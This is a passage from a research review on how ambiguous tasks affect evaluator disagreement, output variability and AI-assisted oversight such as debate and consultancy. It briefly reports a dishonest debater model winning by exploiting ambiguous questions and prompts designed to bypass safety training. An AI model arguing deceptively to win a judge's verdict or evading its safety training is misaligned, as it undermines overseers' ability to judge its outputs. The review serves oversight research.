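For the crowd workers, this is a prospective test, because the researchers sorted the texts before the workers saw them, but they sorted them by other evaluators' verdicts. The equivalent in AI evaluation would be to have several models grade an output and use their disagreement to predict which outputs people will disagree about. That could save money, but it requires an output to grade. The researchers also chose texts from the extremes, which makes the gap look larger than it would in an ordinary set of texts.

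Crowd workers' mistakes can hide the effect of ambiguity. Their 24% disagreement on easy texts is what we would expect if they made mistakes 14% of the time and no text were ambiguous. On the texts that the specialists also coded, the crowd workers agreed slightly more in the hard group (66%) than in the easy one (60%). A study that used only these workers on these texts would have found no effect of ambiguity, even though the specialists' agreement was 33 points lower in the hard group.

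### What happens when someone removes the ambiguity

If ambiguity causes disagreement, clearer instructions should reduce it. Nakamura and colleagues tested this with one of their worst codebooks, which coders used to decide whether a text discussed an adversary's domestic politics. They added clearer definitions, rules about what to include and exclude, and guidance for mixed cases. Agreement among the three human coders rose from an alpha of 0.27 to 0.64.

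That comparison is weak on its own. The coders wrote the new codebook, so they knew what it was supposed to mean, and they had already coded the same texts once. The crowd version is more convincing because the researchers randomly assigned workers to the old codebook (10 workers) or the new one (12), and none of them had helped write either one. On the same 20 texts, disagreement between pairs of workers was 42% with the old codebook and 29% with the new one. The workers' agreement with the three authors was 60% with the old codebook and 66% with the new one, but this difference could easily be chance.

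Two of the smaller models, Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 7B, did worse with the clarified codebook, perhaps because it was longer and harder to follow. Extra detail can make an instruction less ambiguous but harder to apply.

An older experiment in *We're Afraid Language Models Aren't Modeling Ambiguity* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2023) found a larger effect. It used natural language inference, a task in which annotators decide whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or leaves it open. Linguistics students marked a pair of sentences as ambiguous if different readings would lead to different answers, and wrote an unambiguous version for each reading. Nine crowd workers then judged each ambiguous pair.

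For example, nine workers judged whether "John and Anna are married" contradicts "John and Anna are not a couple." Four said it does, and five said the first sentence leaves the question open. When the researchers changed the first sentence to say that John and Anna are married to each other, all nine workers saw a contradiction. When they changed it to say only that both are married, the workers still split 7–2. Across all the ambiguous pairs, agreement (Fleiss' kappa) rose from 0.12 to 0.67 after the researchers clarified the sentences.

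Some of that increase may have come from the procedure. The same workers judged both versions, and in between they had to say which of several interpretations were plausible, so they had already thought about the relevant distinction when they saw the clarified sentences. The students had labelled the pairs beforehand, but the workers saw only ambiguous pairs, so the experiment cannot show whether those labels separate high-disagreement pairs from low-disagreement ones. It does provide good interventional evidence that differing interpretations can cause most of the disagreement on some tasks.

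Liu and colleagues' definition may be more useful for prediction than a general clarity rating because it excludes ambiguity that could not change anyone's answer, but this also makes it narrower than most definitions. *From Disagreement to Understanding* calls ambiguity in sentence meaning a major source of disagreement in this kind of task.

That 2025 paper also counts typos and judgments about what is merely likely as ambiguity, and a broader definition will make ambiguity seem to explain more of the disagreement.

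Both of these experiments involve short texts and fixed answers. In *Contextualized Evaluations*, Malaviya, Chang and colleagues (2024) studied tasks closer to the open-ended ones that matter for AI oversight. They had three models read 3,580 user queries from five collections and kept the 1,881 that all three labeled as needing more context. For "Is coffee good for you?", the missing context might be whether the user has high blood pressure. Evaluators then compared two responses to a query, seeing either the query alone or the query with follow-up questions and answers that filled in the context.

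One comparison kept the responses the same and gave the context only to the evaluators, which isolates the context's effect on their verdicts. The figures are the average share of verdicts that matched the majority verdict.

| Models that wrote the responses | Three human evaluators, without and with context | Five model evaluators, without and with context |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash | 70.7%, 75.0% | 68.0%, 78.3% |
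| Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B | 66.0%, 71.3% | 64.0%, 74.6% |
| Gemma 2 27B and Jamba 1.5 Large | 71.3%, 74.0% | 73.2%, 81.0% |

All three increases for model evaluators were statistically significant, but none of the increases for human evaluators were. When the models that wrote the responses also had the context, one increase for human evaluators was significant, from 66.0% to 74.7%.

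The human evaluators did not clearly do better than chance, even with the context. Three people guessing between two responses would average 75% on this measure, because at least two of them always match. If they also guessed "tie" a third of the time, they would average 63%. Five evaluators guessing between two responses would average 69%, so the model evaluators with context did beat chance, but not by much.

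Context may also have helped by giving the human evaluators a checklist. Those who had context checked each response against every follow-up answer before giving an overall preference, which could make people more consistent even on a clear task. Malaviya and colleagues had in effect rated the queries before any responses existed, but they dropped the ones that didn't need context. The study therefore can't show whether a checklist helps on clear tasks, or whether evaluators agree more on them.

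An intervention can also be set up so that it is almost certain to succeed. *Neurosymbolic Auditing of Natural-Language Software Requirements* (2026) describes a system that translates each of 64 requirements for a dialysis machine into formal logic five times, then checks whether the translations are equivalent. It flagged 12 requirements. One problem was a pair of rules for flow rates of "0 to 200" and "200 to 400", which made it unclear which rule applied at exactly 200. After the system clarified the wording, it flagged none, and agreement between translations rose from 44% to 100%.

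But the system used disagreement between translations to find the problems, guide the clarification and measure success, so near-perfect agreement is not surprising. The 44% agreement figure and the count of 52 unflagged requirements probably measure different things, because if those 52 had equivalent translations every time, agreement could not have been below 81%. A clarified rule could still be wrong for the patient, even if all its translations agree.

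### Causes that researchers assign afterwards

Retrospective studies can at least show how much disagreement an ambiguity score might predict. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) examined two large collections in which several people compared each pair of model responses. Annotators had opposing preferences on 39% of pairs in one collection and 24% in the other. The researchers read samples of the disputed pairs and assigned causes, often more than one per pair.

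They judged that an underspecified task played a part in 20% of the sampled disagreements from one collection and 22% from the other. In one example, the prompt asked the model to pretend to be a PostgreSQL database server. One response described itself in character, and the other printed a database prompt and waited for a command. Differences over response length and formatting were at least as common, at 38% and 44% for length and 20% and 32% for formatting.

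On these figures, even a perfect ambiguity score would miss most disagreements, but the share it would miss depends on what counts as ambiguity. Malaviya and colleagues treat the desired length of an answer as missing context, so by their standard every disagreement about length also counts as underspecification.

The 20–22% figure also doesn't show whether ambiguous tasks cause more disagreement than clear ones, because the researchers assigned causes only where people disagreed. If 20% of the pairs on which annotators agreed also came from underspecified prompts, underspecification would be unrelated to disagreement. On the other hand, the researchers counted a task as underspecified only when the two responses reflected different interpretations, so they could have missed equally ambiguous prompts where both responses happened to reflect the same one.

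The same problem affects *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences Among Language Models* (Zhang, Sleight and colleagues, 2025). Three models judged whether 5,000 responses complied with the Model Spec, OpenAI's published rules for how its models should behave. Their agreement, measured by Fleiss' kappa, was 0.42. The researchers read cases where the models disagreed and concluded that most of the disagreements came from different interpretations of the rules.

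In one case, a parent wanted a home-school science curriculum without evolution or climate change, and the response supplied one. OpenAI's o3 passed the response because it contained nothing false. Claude 4 Sonnet failed it because leaving out well-established theories made it less accurate. The reading-based model predicts this disagreement, because the rule about accuracy has two readings and the response satisfies only one.

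But the ambiguity here is in the grading rules, and the researchers diagnosed it after seeing the verdicts. They had also selected many of their scenarios by how much twelve models' responses diverged, which can't be measured before any output exists. A general difference in strictness, rather than in how the evaluators interpreted the rules, could also explain a good part of the disagreement. Claude 4 Sonnet flagged 48.1% of responses and o3 flagged 35.5%, so they were bound to disagree on at least 12.6% of responses, and they disagreed on 32.5%. However, the researchers found that neither model was stricter in every context.

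### Can models contradict each other without ambiguity?

Rhodes (2026) argues in *Not Self-Decidable* that some disagreement between evaluators has a different cause. He asked four models whether checking an AI agent's compliance with each of 832 conditions called for ordinary code or judgment. For example, code can check whether a firm disclosed a conflict of interest within three business days, but deciding whether the conflict was "material" takes judgment.

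Pairs of models agreed almost perfectly on conditions with an obvious answer, with a kappa of 0.92 to 0.99, but kappa fell to between 0.20 and 0.50 on conditions from the EU AI Act and US financial guidance. Llama 3.1 classified 145 of the 231 regulatory conditions as checkable by code, while GPT-4o classified only 41 that way. Rhodes argues that truly ambiguous conditions would have drawn uncertain answers from all the models, but the models gave confident answers that contradicted each other.

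This part of the argument is fairly weak. People who each notice only one reading will also contradict each other confidently, as the engineers who split 7–6 over a pronoun may well have done. And the models couldn't express doubt, because the instructions told them to choose one label and not to hedge.

Rhodes has better evidence from rewording. He put neutral phrases around the conditions without changing their meaning, so a model with a stable reading of a condition should have given it the same label. GPT-4o changed its label on 44% of the disputed conditions and 7% of the undisputed ones. For Claude Opus, the figures were 33% and 5%. But the pattern held for only some of the four models, and Llama 3.1 changed its label more often on the undisputed conditions (27%) than on the disputed ones (20%).

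He also tested the ambiguity explanation by giving the models much fuller instructions, with a decision procedure and eight worked examples. He had said in advance that a drop of more than five percentage points in the share of disputed conditions would support it. The share fell from 65% to 34% for the EU AI Act and from 52% to 32% for the financial guidance. By that standard, vague instructions caused a large part of the disagreement on regulatory text. The share stayed at 33% for a third set of conditions, taken from the rules for an AI agent that handles credit.

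However, the new agreement was often wrong. With the fuller instructions, the models agreed unanimously on 71 regulatory conditions they had previously disputed, but only 57.7% of those labels were correct. A majority vote had previously scored 49.3% on the same conditions, and always answering "code can check this" would have scored 74.6%. When Rhodes swapped in eight different worked examples that were equally correct, 75.9% of the newly unanimous labels were correct, on a partly different set of conditions.

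These accuracy figures are unreliable, because another language model supplied the reference answers for the regulatory text, and Rhodes accepts that some conditions have no right answer. Still, they suggest that testing an ambiguity score only against disagreement is risky. With the original instructions, all four models agreed that code could check 41 of the credit agent's 73 conditions. According to the reference labels, seven of those 41 needed judgment, but a measure of disagreement would have counted all seven as easy.

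## Do models give more varied outputs on ambiguous tasks?

An ambiguous instruction makes a model's outputs vary only if the model switches between readings. Suppose the office is again evenly split over whether "the summary" means the meeting or the report. If a model also picks each reading half the time, 50% of pairs of runs will produce different summaries. If it picks the meeting 95% of the time, only $2 \times 0.95 \times 0.05 = 9.5\%$ of pairs will differ, even though the people grading the outputs are still evenly split.

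The chance that two runs of a model adopt different readings is $1 - \sum_i p_i^2$, the same formula as for two colleagues, where $p_i$ is now the probability that the model adopts reading $i$. An ambiguity rating estimates how divided people are, so it predicts how much outputs vary only to the extent that the model chooses readings as people do. Training that pulls a model towards the average user's preferences is one reason to expect models to be less divided than people.

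Outputs also vary on clear tasks, because models make mistakes and because some clear tasks have many acceptable answers.

Most of the studies below start with a clear task and make it ambiguous. That is a good way to learn how ambiguity affects outputs, but it can't show whether a rater would have spotted the ambiguous tasks. None of the studies asks people to rate the ambiguity of ordinary tasks and then measures how much the outputs vary.

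### Unclear versions of coding tasks

Richter and Papadakis (2026) ran the most direct test in *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence*. They used three sets of Python tasks: 378 beginner exercises from MBPP, 164 short functions from HumanEval and 182 competition problems from LiveCodeBench. They compared each original task with less clear versions from two earlier papers, both of which Papadakis co-wrote.

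*When Prompts Go Wrong* (2025) supplied three versions of every MBPP task. The ambiguous version has several plausible interpretations, the incomplete version leaves out at least one requirement, and the contradictory version has conflicting requirements. *When Prompt Under-Specification Improves Code Correctness* (2026) supplied one underspecified version each of HumanEval and LiveCodeBench. In every case, the correct program was still the one the original task called for.

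Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-4.1-mini and Qwen3-32B each wrote up to 25 programs per task. Richter and Papadakis treated two programs as the same if they gave identical results on every input in the original tests. They measured inconsistency as the chance that two random programs for the same task give different results on a random test input.

On average, inconsistency was 2.79 times as high on the underspecified tasks, which supports the hypothesis that ambiguity makes outputs more varied. The accompanying chart covers only Claude Sonnet 4.5, so the figure may be for that model alone.

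Models do not give more varied outputs on most individual ambiguous tasks. When models wrote ten programs for each underspecified MBPP task, all ten behaved identically on 50.3% to 73.0% of tasks, depending on the model and the kind of rewriting. Checking for variation among ten programs would therefore have missed between half and nearly three quarters of these tasks.

One of the original MBPP tasks shows how this can happen. It asks for the maximum value in a list that mixes numbers with text. Claude Sonnet 4.5 returned the largest number every time, whether or not it was a whole number, but the hidden tests required the largest integer. People could easily read the request either way, but repeated runs of the model produced only one reading.

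The exact percentages need some caution because a few are inconsistent with each other. Each extra program should reveal a difference on fewer new tasks than the one before, since differences tend to appear earliest on the most variable tasks. On the ambiguous MBPP tasks, the share on which Claude's programs all behaved alike fell by 13.5 points, from 100% with one program to 86.5% with five. It should then have fallen by at most 17 points between five programs and ten, but it fell by 26.7, to 59.8%. For Qwen3 on HumanEval, the share fell by only 3.1 points between five programs and ten, then by 46.9 points between ten and 25.

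Something besides the number of programs probably changed between these runs. The main finding still holds, since 14 of the 15 published rates at 25 programs are above 40%.

### Harmless and harmful convergence

Richter and Papadakis call it "semantic collapse" when every sampled program behaves the same way. This is harmful only if the requester wanted different behaviour, which nobody can tell from the outputs alone.

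The published figures for GPT-4.1-mini allow a comparison at ten programs per task:

| Tasks | All ten behave alike | All ten alike and wrong | All ten alike and wrong on the original tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| MBPP, ambiguous | 50.3% | 23.0% | 11.1% |
| MBPP, incomplete | 56.1% | 32.3% | 11.1% |
| MBPP, contradictory | 57.1% | 49.7% | 11.1% |
| HumanEval, underspecified | 76.2% | 11.0% | 3.0% |
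| LiveCodeBench, underspecified | 53.3% | 31.9% | 32.4% |

On the ambiguous MBPP tasks, the model converged on the intended behaviour about as often as on a wrong one. On the contradictory tasks, when it converged, it was almost always on a wrong behaviour. This is unsurprising, because a program can satisfy one of two conflicting requirements and still fail tests that check the other. "Wrong" here means different from the original task, so an evaluator who shared the model's reading would pass the program.

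Rewriting the LiveCodeBench tasks to be underspecified had almost no effect on harmful convergence. Across the three models, the rate on the rewritten tasks was 0.92 to 1.00 times the rate on the originals. This is probably because the rewritten tasks still included sample inputs and outputs, which supplied much of the missing information. The models' success rate on a single attempt fell by only two or three points, compared with 36 to 67 points on MBPP. A rater who looked only at the prose of these tasks could correctly call it badly underspecified, but the full instructions, including the examples, were nearly as clear as before.

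LiveCodeBench also shows that a model can be consistently wrong even when the task isn't ambiguous. The problems are hard, and GPT-4.1-mini converged on a wrong program for about a third of the originals.

Some tools for clarifying coding requests ask the user a question only when sampled programs differ. Richter and Papadakis simulated this approach with GPT-4.1-mini, while another language model, which was given the intended behaviour, played the user. On the ambiguous MBPP tasks, the success rate rose from 36.4% to 46.8% after one question and eventually to 51.3%, compared with 75.8% on the original tasks.

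By the end of these conversations, the model had converged on a wrong program for the other 48.7% of tasks, so the questions had removed all of the variation but only some of the errors. The tool based its questions on differences between the model's own programs. If two wrong programs handled an empty list differently, for example, the tool would ask about empty lists, and the user would never get a chance to correct the larger misunderstanding that both programs shared.

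### How many identical runs are enough?

Ten identical outputs don't prove that the eleventh will match. Suppose that on each run the model has a probability greater than $\varepsilon$ of doing something it has not done so far. The chance that $k$ independent runs all miss this is less than $(1-\varepsilon)^k$. To keep that chance below some small number $\delta$, we need $(1-\varepsilon)^k \le \delta$, which gives

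$$k = \left\lceil \frac{\log \delta}{\log(1-\varepsilon)} \right\rceil$$

where the brackets mean rounding up. For $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and $\delta = 0.05$, this is $-2.996 / -0.01005 \approx 298.1$, or 299 runs, which Richter and Papadakis round to 300. So it takes about 300 identical runs to be 95% confident that other behaviours turn up less than 1% of the time.

The same formula shows how little a short series of runs rules out:

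| Identical runs | Other behaviours could still occur up to this often (95% confidence) |
|---|---|
| 3 | 63% |
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 25 | 11% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 299 | 1% |

Richter and Papadakis estimate that 300 runs on each of the 378 MBPP tasks would cost over $391 with Claude Sonnet 4.5, and they consider this prohibitive for large-scale use. But that is about a dollar per task, and a research team that is about to pay experts to grade the outputs might find it affordable, at least for short tasks like these.

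A larger problem is that the bound applies to one model with one set of settings, which spending more money wouldn't fix. When Richter and Papadakis raised GPT-4.1-mini's temperature (a setting that makes a model's choices more random) from 0.2 to 1.0, harmful convergence on the same original MBPP tasks fell from 15.1% to 10.3%.

The result also depends on how the researcher looks for differences. Richter and Papadakis repeated part of the analysis with 1,000 model-written test inputs per task instead of the original tests. For Claude on the underspecified LiveCodeBench tasks, this cut harmful convergence by about half, so many programs that had seemed identical were not. On most of the other task sets, the new inputs revealed slightly fewer differences than the old ones. Researchers who study summaries or advice have no test inputs, so they must decide when two outputs differ in substance.

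### Deleting details from an agent's instructions

Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *LHAW*, studied agents, which are models that carry out long tasks with tools such as a web browser and a file system. They started with complete instructions and deleted details. Before any agent tried the altered task, a language model scored each detail on two questions:

- Criticality: would the task fail if the agent used the wrong value? (0 for no, 0.5 for a partly degraded result, 1 for yes.)
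- Guessability: could the agent recover the right value by itself? (0 for impossible, 0.5 for possible, 1 for obvious.)

The two scores combine into a priority score:

$$\text{priority} = \text{criticality} \times (1 - \text{guessability})$$

For example, one instruction is to calculate wages from an attendance file and save them as "april-payroll.xlsx". If someone deletes the output file's name from the instruction, the agent can't guess it and the task will fail, so its priority is $1 \times (1 - 0) = 1$. The attendance file's name is just as critical, but the agent might find the file by looking in the folder, so its priority is $1 \times (1 - 0.5) = 0.5$. A detail the agent is sure to infer has a priority of 0, however critical it is.

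This is close to a pre-output ambiguity score, and it usefully ignores gaps that don't matter. However, the scoring model also received "grounding data", which can include a correct run of the original task or its grading criteria. A rater who sees only the altered instruction would have less information.

Pu and colleagues then classified the altered tasks by having an agent attempt each one, apparently three times. In the largest published set of results, Gemini 3 Flash attempted 233 variants of tasks from TheAgentCompany, a benchmark that simulates office work at a software company.

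| Class | What happened in the trials | Variants | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome-critical | Every attempt failed | 146 | 63% |
| Divergent | At least one attempt succeeded, but results differed | 54 | 23% |
| Benign | Every attempt succeeded | 15 | 6% |
| New task | Every attempt reached the same answer, which fits the altered instruction but not the original | 18 | 8% |

The "new task" class is for deletions that leave a clear instruction behind. For instance, deleting the age range from a request to find all users aged 18 to 34 leaves a clear request to find all users.

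These classes mix variability with success, so the 54 divergent variants are not a count of the tasks with varied outputs. An agent that failed in three different ways and an agent that made the same mistake three times would both be classed as outcome-critical. Three attempts are also so few that, by the sampling bound, three failures in a row are compatible with a success rate as high as 63%.

The deletion does not explain every failure either. Even with full instructions, Gemini 3 Flash completed the original tasks behind the final benchmark's 40 outcome-critical variants in only 63% of cases.

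Pu and colleagues do not report, even in their appendices, whether variants with high priority scores failed or diverged more often than variants with low ones. This comparison is the obvious test of the score, and it would be easy to make because their pipeline records both the score and the result.

The existing variants might not give the score a fair test, however, because Pu and colleagues had already selected them. They kept 13 of 33 office tasks on which models passed at least half of the intermediate checks on average, and they used the priority score to help choose which details to delete. If nearly all of the deleted details had high scores, the score would have little chance to separate good outcomes from bad ones. A better test would deliberately delete some details with a score of 0 and check that most of those deletions were harmless. (The shares of each class in the final benchmark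 of 285 variants can't help either, because Pu and colleagues sampled variants to reach target proportions.)

Results also depend on whether a detail is deleted or replaced with vague wording. One office task asks for header cells in sky blue, with an exact colour code. Deleting the detail leaves an instruction to change the background colour, while the vague version asks for "a specific shade of blue". Across the office tasks, every attempt failed on 76% of variants with vague wording, compared with 63% of those with deletions. The divergent share was also lower with vague wording, at 17% compared with 23%. Pu and colleagues suggest that vague phrases lead agents to make confident wrong assumptions, whereas a missing detail is easier to notice. If so, hidden ambiguity could harm the results more and also be harder to detect from them.

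A variant's class also depends on the agent. On SWE-Bench Pro, a set of coding tasks, GPT-5.2 solved none of the 31 variants in the outcome-critical class, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 45% of them given the same incomplete instructions.

### What happened when agents could ask

Pu and colleagues also let the agents ask questions of a simulated user, a language model that had the complete instruction. The results were clearest on MCP-Atlas, a benchmark of tasks that require a variety of software tools. The table shows the share of variants on which at least one of three attempts succeeded.

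| Agent | One detail removed: without questions, with questions | Two details removed: without questions, with questions |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 60.5%, 73.7% | 38.7%, 80.6% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 50.0%, 71.1% | 43.5%, 72.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 44.7%, 68.4% | 40.3%, 77.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 44.7%, 76.3% | 35.5%, 67.7% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 52.6%, 63.2% | 38.7%, 66.1% |

Asking questions raised the agents' average score by 20 points when one detail was missing and by 34 points when two were. With questions, the agents scored about the same in both groups (71% and 73%), so the larger gain mostly reflects a lower starting score. The agents also recovered more of their lost performance when two details were missing (about 59%, compared with 44%), if we take their 96% average on the original tasks as the ceiling. The two groups contain different tasks, though, so they may differ in more than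 the number of missing details.

This doesn't necessarily contradict the hypothesis that assistance helps less on ambiguous tasks, because the simulated user knew exactly what was missing. In a sandwiching experiment, the assistant usually doesn't know what the requester meant, and the people it helps are judging work rather than doing it.

Variation between attempts was a poor predictor of where asking questions would help. On MCP-Atlas, letting agents ask questions raised average success from 10% to 63% on the outcome-critical variants, but only from 65% to 73% on the divergent variants, where attempts had mixed success. Average success on the benign variants stayed at 94%. An agent that asked only when its attempts had mixed success would have missed most of the benefit.

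Many agents didn't ask questions, even though their instructions warned that information might be missing. On SWE-Bench Pro, Gemini 3 Flash never asked and Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 11% of attempts, and neither solved more variants as a result. GPT-5.2 asked in 81% of attempts and gained 22 points. On the office tasks, however, it asked in 87% of attempts but gained only 6.5 points.

### Defaults that change with the model

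The coding and agent studies mostly compare repeated attempts at the same instruction. *What Prompts Don't Say* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) examines what happens when the rest of the instruction changes or when a company updates the model.

They collected 60 plausible requirements, 20 for each of three jobs: giving travel advice, writing product descriptions and explaining code. One requirement for travel advice was to mention visa rules. Each prompt stated ten of the 20 requirements for its job and left out the other ten. Automatic checks, which agreed with a human reviewer 95.6% of the time, then checked the outputs against all 20.

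In 41.1% of cases, GPT-4o, o3-mini and Llama 3.3 70B met an unstated requirement at least 98% of the time. That share was 70.7% for format requirements, such as starting with a summary, but 22.9% for conditional requirements, such as warning about the weather when it might affect a trip. In two other tasks, health advice and lesson planning, the overall share was lower, at 25.1%.

A rater who only counts missing details will therefore overestimate how much some of them matter. A rater can see in advance what kind of detail is missing, and this seems to be a good predictor of whether a model will fill the gap. The guessability score in *LHAW* is meant to capture this.

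How often a model met a requirement varied more across prompts when the requirement was unstated, with a standard deviation of 8.9 percentage points, more than twice the figure for stated requirements. Conflicts between some requirements add to the variation. After Yang, Shi and colleagues excluded the conflicting requirements, the standard deviation was 0.8 points for stated requirements and between 7 and 8 for unstated ones.

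Updates to the models had a similar effect. Between its May and August 2024 versions, GPT-4o became 48% less likely to produce easily skimmed text when the prompt didn't ask for it. Across six versions of GPT-4o and Llama, performance on 5.9% of unstated requirements dropped by more than 20% after an update, almost twice the rate for stated ones.

A model can give uniform outputs on an ambiguous task for months, and the ambiguity may become apparent only when a new version has a different default. A few runs each of several models will probably reveal more ambiguity than many runs of one.

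Stating every requirement only partly solves the problem, because models miss more requirements when the list is long. They met 98.7% of requirements when a prompt stated one at a time, but with 19 at once, GPT-4o met only 85.0% and Llama 3.3 met 79.7%. *When Prompt Under-Specification Improves Code Correctness* also concludes that more detailed descriptions don't necessarily lead to better code.

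*Revisiting Prompt Sensitivity in Large Language Models for Text Classification* (Pecher, Spiegel and colleagues, 2026) found a less regular pattern with small Llama models. It compared ten wordings of a bare prompt with ten wordings that named the task and the possible answers. On MMLU exam questions, Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy had a standard deviation of 14.4 points across the bare prompts and 0.6 across the fuller ones. But when the models sorted news stories by topic, the fuller prompts sometimes produced more variation.

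Salinas and Morstatter (2024), in *The Butterfly Effect of Altering Prompts*, made an early attempt to link human disagreement with unstable outputs and found very little connection. They asked GPT-3.5 and three sizes of Llama 2 to label online comments as toxic or not. At least 100 people had already labelled each comment. They varied the prompt in ways that should not matter, such as adding a space or "Thank you", and in more drastic ways, such as adding text meant to bypass the model's safety training.

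They expected the models to change their answers most on the comments that divided people. Across all the prompt changes, the correlation between human disagreement and changes in the model's answers was negative for every model, from -0.15 to -0.37. It was most negative for the bypass attempts, which often produced refusals or unusable answers. With only the small prompt changes, the correlation was 0.12 for GPT-3.5 and 0.15 for the largest Llama model, which would explain about 2% of the variation. These are old models, and the people disagreed about the comments rather than the instruction. In Rhodes's later test, GPT-4o changed its label far more often on disputed conditions than on undisputed ones.

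### What ten identical outputs can show

Low variability in a model's outputs is some evidence of which readings the model adopts, but much weaker evidence of which readings people hold. A model with a strong default can give uniform outputs that split the evaluators evenly. Outputs can also vary a lot while each one is easy to judge, for example if a model alternates between summarising the meeting and summarising the report but every evaluator wanted the meeting.

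Different readings can also lead to the same output. Nahum, Nayman and colleagues (2026), in *From Answers to Interpretations*, give the example of asking for the world's tallest building, where measuring to the tip or to the highest occupied floor may give the same answer. The question is still ambiguous, but this does no harm, at least until someone asks a follow-up question. A model that knows only one relevant fact may also give the same answer to every reading, which hides an ambiguity that can be harmful. Conversely, a clear question about a database can produce many different but equally valid queries.

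Nahum and colleagues tested whether detecting ambiguity requires answers. They had models list possible clarifications of a question, then scored its ambiguity either by how varied the clarified meanings were or by how much a model's answers to the clarified versions differed. Averaged over three collections with known ambiguity labels, the meaning-based score had an AUC of 0.63 and the best answer-based score had 0.61. Neither was good, since guessing gives 0.50, but the meaning-based score can be computed before any answer exists and used 4 to 26 times fewer output tokens.

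The answers also depended on the model that gave them. When Nahum and colleagues used a smaller model to answer the same clarifications, the AUC on one collection fell by up to 0.04, although the questions' ambiguity had not changed.

Uniform outputs are still some evidence that a task is clear. Suppose that half of all tasks are ambiguous, and that ten runs agree on 60% of ambiguous tasks (within the range for MBPP) and 85% of clear ones (a guess). The chance that a task is ambiguous then falls from 50% to $0.60/(0.60+0.85) = 41\%$ if all ten outputs match, and rises to $0.40/(0.40+0.15) = 73\%$ if at least one differs. On these assumptions, a difference between outputs is a useful warning of ambiguity, but ten matching outputs lower the chance of ambiguity only slightly.

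Matching outputs reduce the evaluators' work, because grading one of them is nearly as informative as grading all ten. Also, if two evaluators disagree about different runs that behave identically, the disagreement must come from the evaluators rather than the outputs.

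## Does ambiguity reduce how much assistance helps non-expert evaluators?

No sandwiching experiment appears to report how much assistance helped at different ambiguity scores. The same seems true of experiments on related kinds of assisted evaluation, such as critique (a model points out flaws in an output), debate (two models argue for opposite answers and a judge picks one) and consultancy (a single model argues for one answer, which may be wrong). So the claim that assistance helps less on ambiguous tasks is still untested.

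*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) split its results by judges' prior beliefs rather than by ambiguity. People judged claims about COVID-19. Debate raised their overall accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%, while consultancy lowered it from 61.4% to 60.0%. Among judges with mainstream beliefs, consultancy lowered accuracy from 63.4% to 55.9%.

*Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) describes a test of AI help on fact-checking items where the AI was less confident. The AI was also less accurate than the human raters on those items, so its help could have misled them, though its search results and quotations might still have been useful. An AI's low confidence isn't an ambiguity rating, but someone could have rated the items in either study for ambiguity in advance with little extra work.

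Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) explain in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* that many oversight methods break a hard task into smaller ones and assume that one person can judge each of these clearly and correctly. On fuzzy tasks, even experts may disagree about the smaller ones, so it would be worth knowing whether ambiguity reduces how much assistance helps non-experts. Bowkis and colleagues suggest measuring how much oversight methods help non-experts on tasks that are easy for a domain expert to judge. That would be useful, but it would leave out the tasks on which experts disagree.

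### Why the gain could shrink or grow

Suppose evaluators must pass or fail an output, and the task has two readings that call for opposite verdicts. The requester meant one of them. Evaluators who share the requester's reading give the right verdict 60% of the time alone and 75% with an assistant. Those with the other reading are just as skilled, but they judge the output by the wrong reading, so they give the right verdict only 40% of the time alone and 25% with the assistant.

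If a share $r$ of evaluators has the requester's reading, and evaluators judge correctly by their own reading with probability $a$, their overall accuracy is

$$r\,a + (1-r)(1-a)$$

The effect of assistance then depends on what it does to $r$:

| Situation | Evaluators with the requester's reading, before and after help | Accuracy, before and after help | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear task | 100%, 100% | 60%, 75% | 15 points |
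| Ambiguous task, assistant only supplies facts | 50%, 50% | 50%, 50% | 0 points |
| Ambiguous task, assistant helps people find the requester's reading | 50%, 90% | 50%, 70% | 20 points |
| Ambiguous task, assistant argues for the other reading | 50%, 20% | 50%, 35% | −15 points |

In an extreme case, an assistant that only supplies facts makes each evaluator better at judging by their own reading of the task, and the improvements cancel out. But often both readings lead to the same verdict, as with the blank email, and the ambiguity does no harm.

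An assistant that corrects misunderstandings can help non-experts more on an ambiguous task than on a clear one. Listing the possible readings may not be enough, since the evaluator still has to work out which one the requester meant. A larger gain also doesn't necessarily close more of the gap between non-experts and experts. Suppose experts know the intended reading and score 90% on both tasks. If assistance raises non-experts' scores from 60% to 75% on the clear task and from 50% to 70% on the ambiguous one, it closes half the gap in both cases (15/30 and 20/40).

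There is some evidence that models argue for whichever reading supports their answer. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024), researchers read 24 debates in which the judge, Gemini 1.5 Pro, had chosen the wrong answer. Twelve were about questions from the TruthfulQA dataset, and in six of those the dishonest debater won by interpreting an ambiguous question in a way that favored its answer. The other twelve were about logical reasoning problems, and the judge's faulty logic caused 11 of those errors.

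The researchers read only debates that had gone wrong, so we can't tell whether ambiguous questions produced more errors than clear ones. The judge was also a model, whereas *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) used human judges. The researchers in that study labelled the causes of wrong verdicts in debates and consultancies, and an error could have several causes. In either format, they attributed at most 8% of errors to questions that hinged on slight differences in meaning, and up to 17% to judges misreading or misinterpreting the question. A judge can misread a clear question, so not all of these cases necessarily involve ambiguity.

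If a task has no settled answer, researchers may be able to measure only how assistance makes people feel. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) describes a subjective labelling task in which most kinds of AI suggestion made annotators feel more confident and report understanding the task better. The share of comprehension checks they failed, 11.6% overall, did not change significantly. People who all see the same suggestion might also agree more with one another, even if the suggestion ignores a reasonable reading.

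### Errors in the answer key

Mistakes in the answer key can also shrink the measured gain, even when assistance works as well as before. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives a formula for how an unreliable grader affects measured accuracy. The grader in that paper is a language model, but the same formula applies to an answer key.

Let $a$ be the evaluators' true accuracy. Let $q_1$ be the chance that the key marks a correct verdict as correct, and $q_0$ the chance that it marks an incorrect verdict as incorrect. The measured accuracy is

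$$m = (q_0 + q_1 - 1)\,a + (1 - q_0)$$
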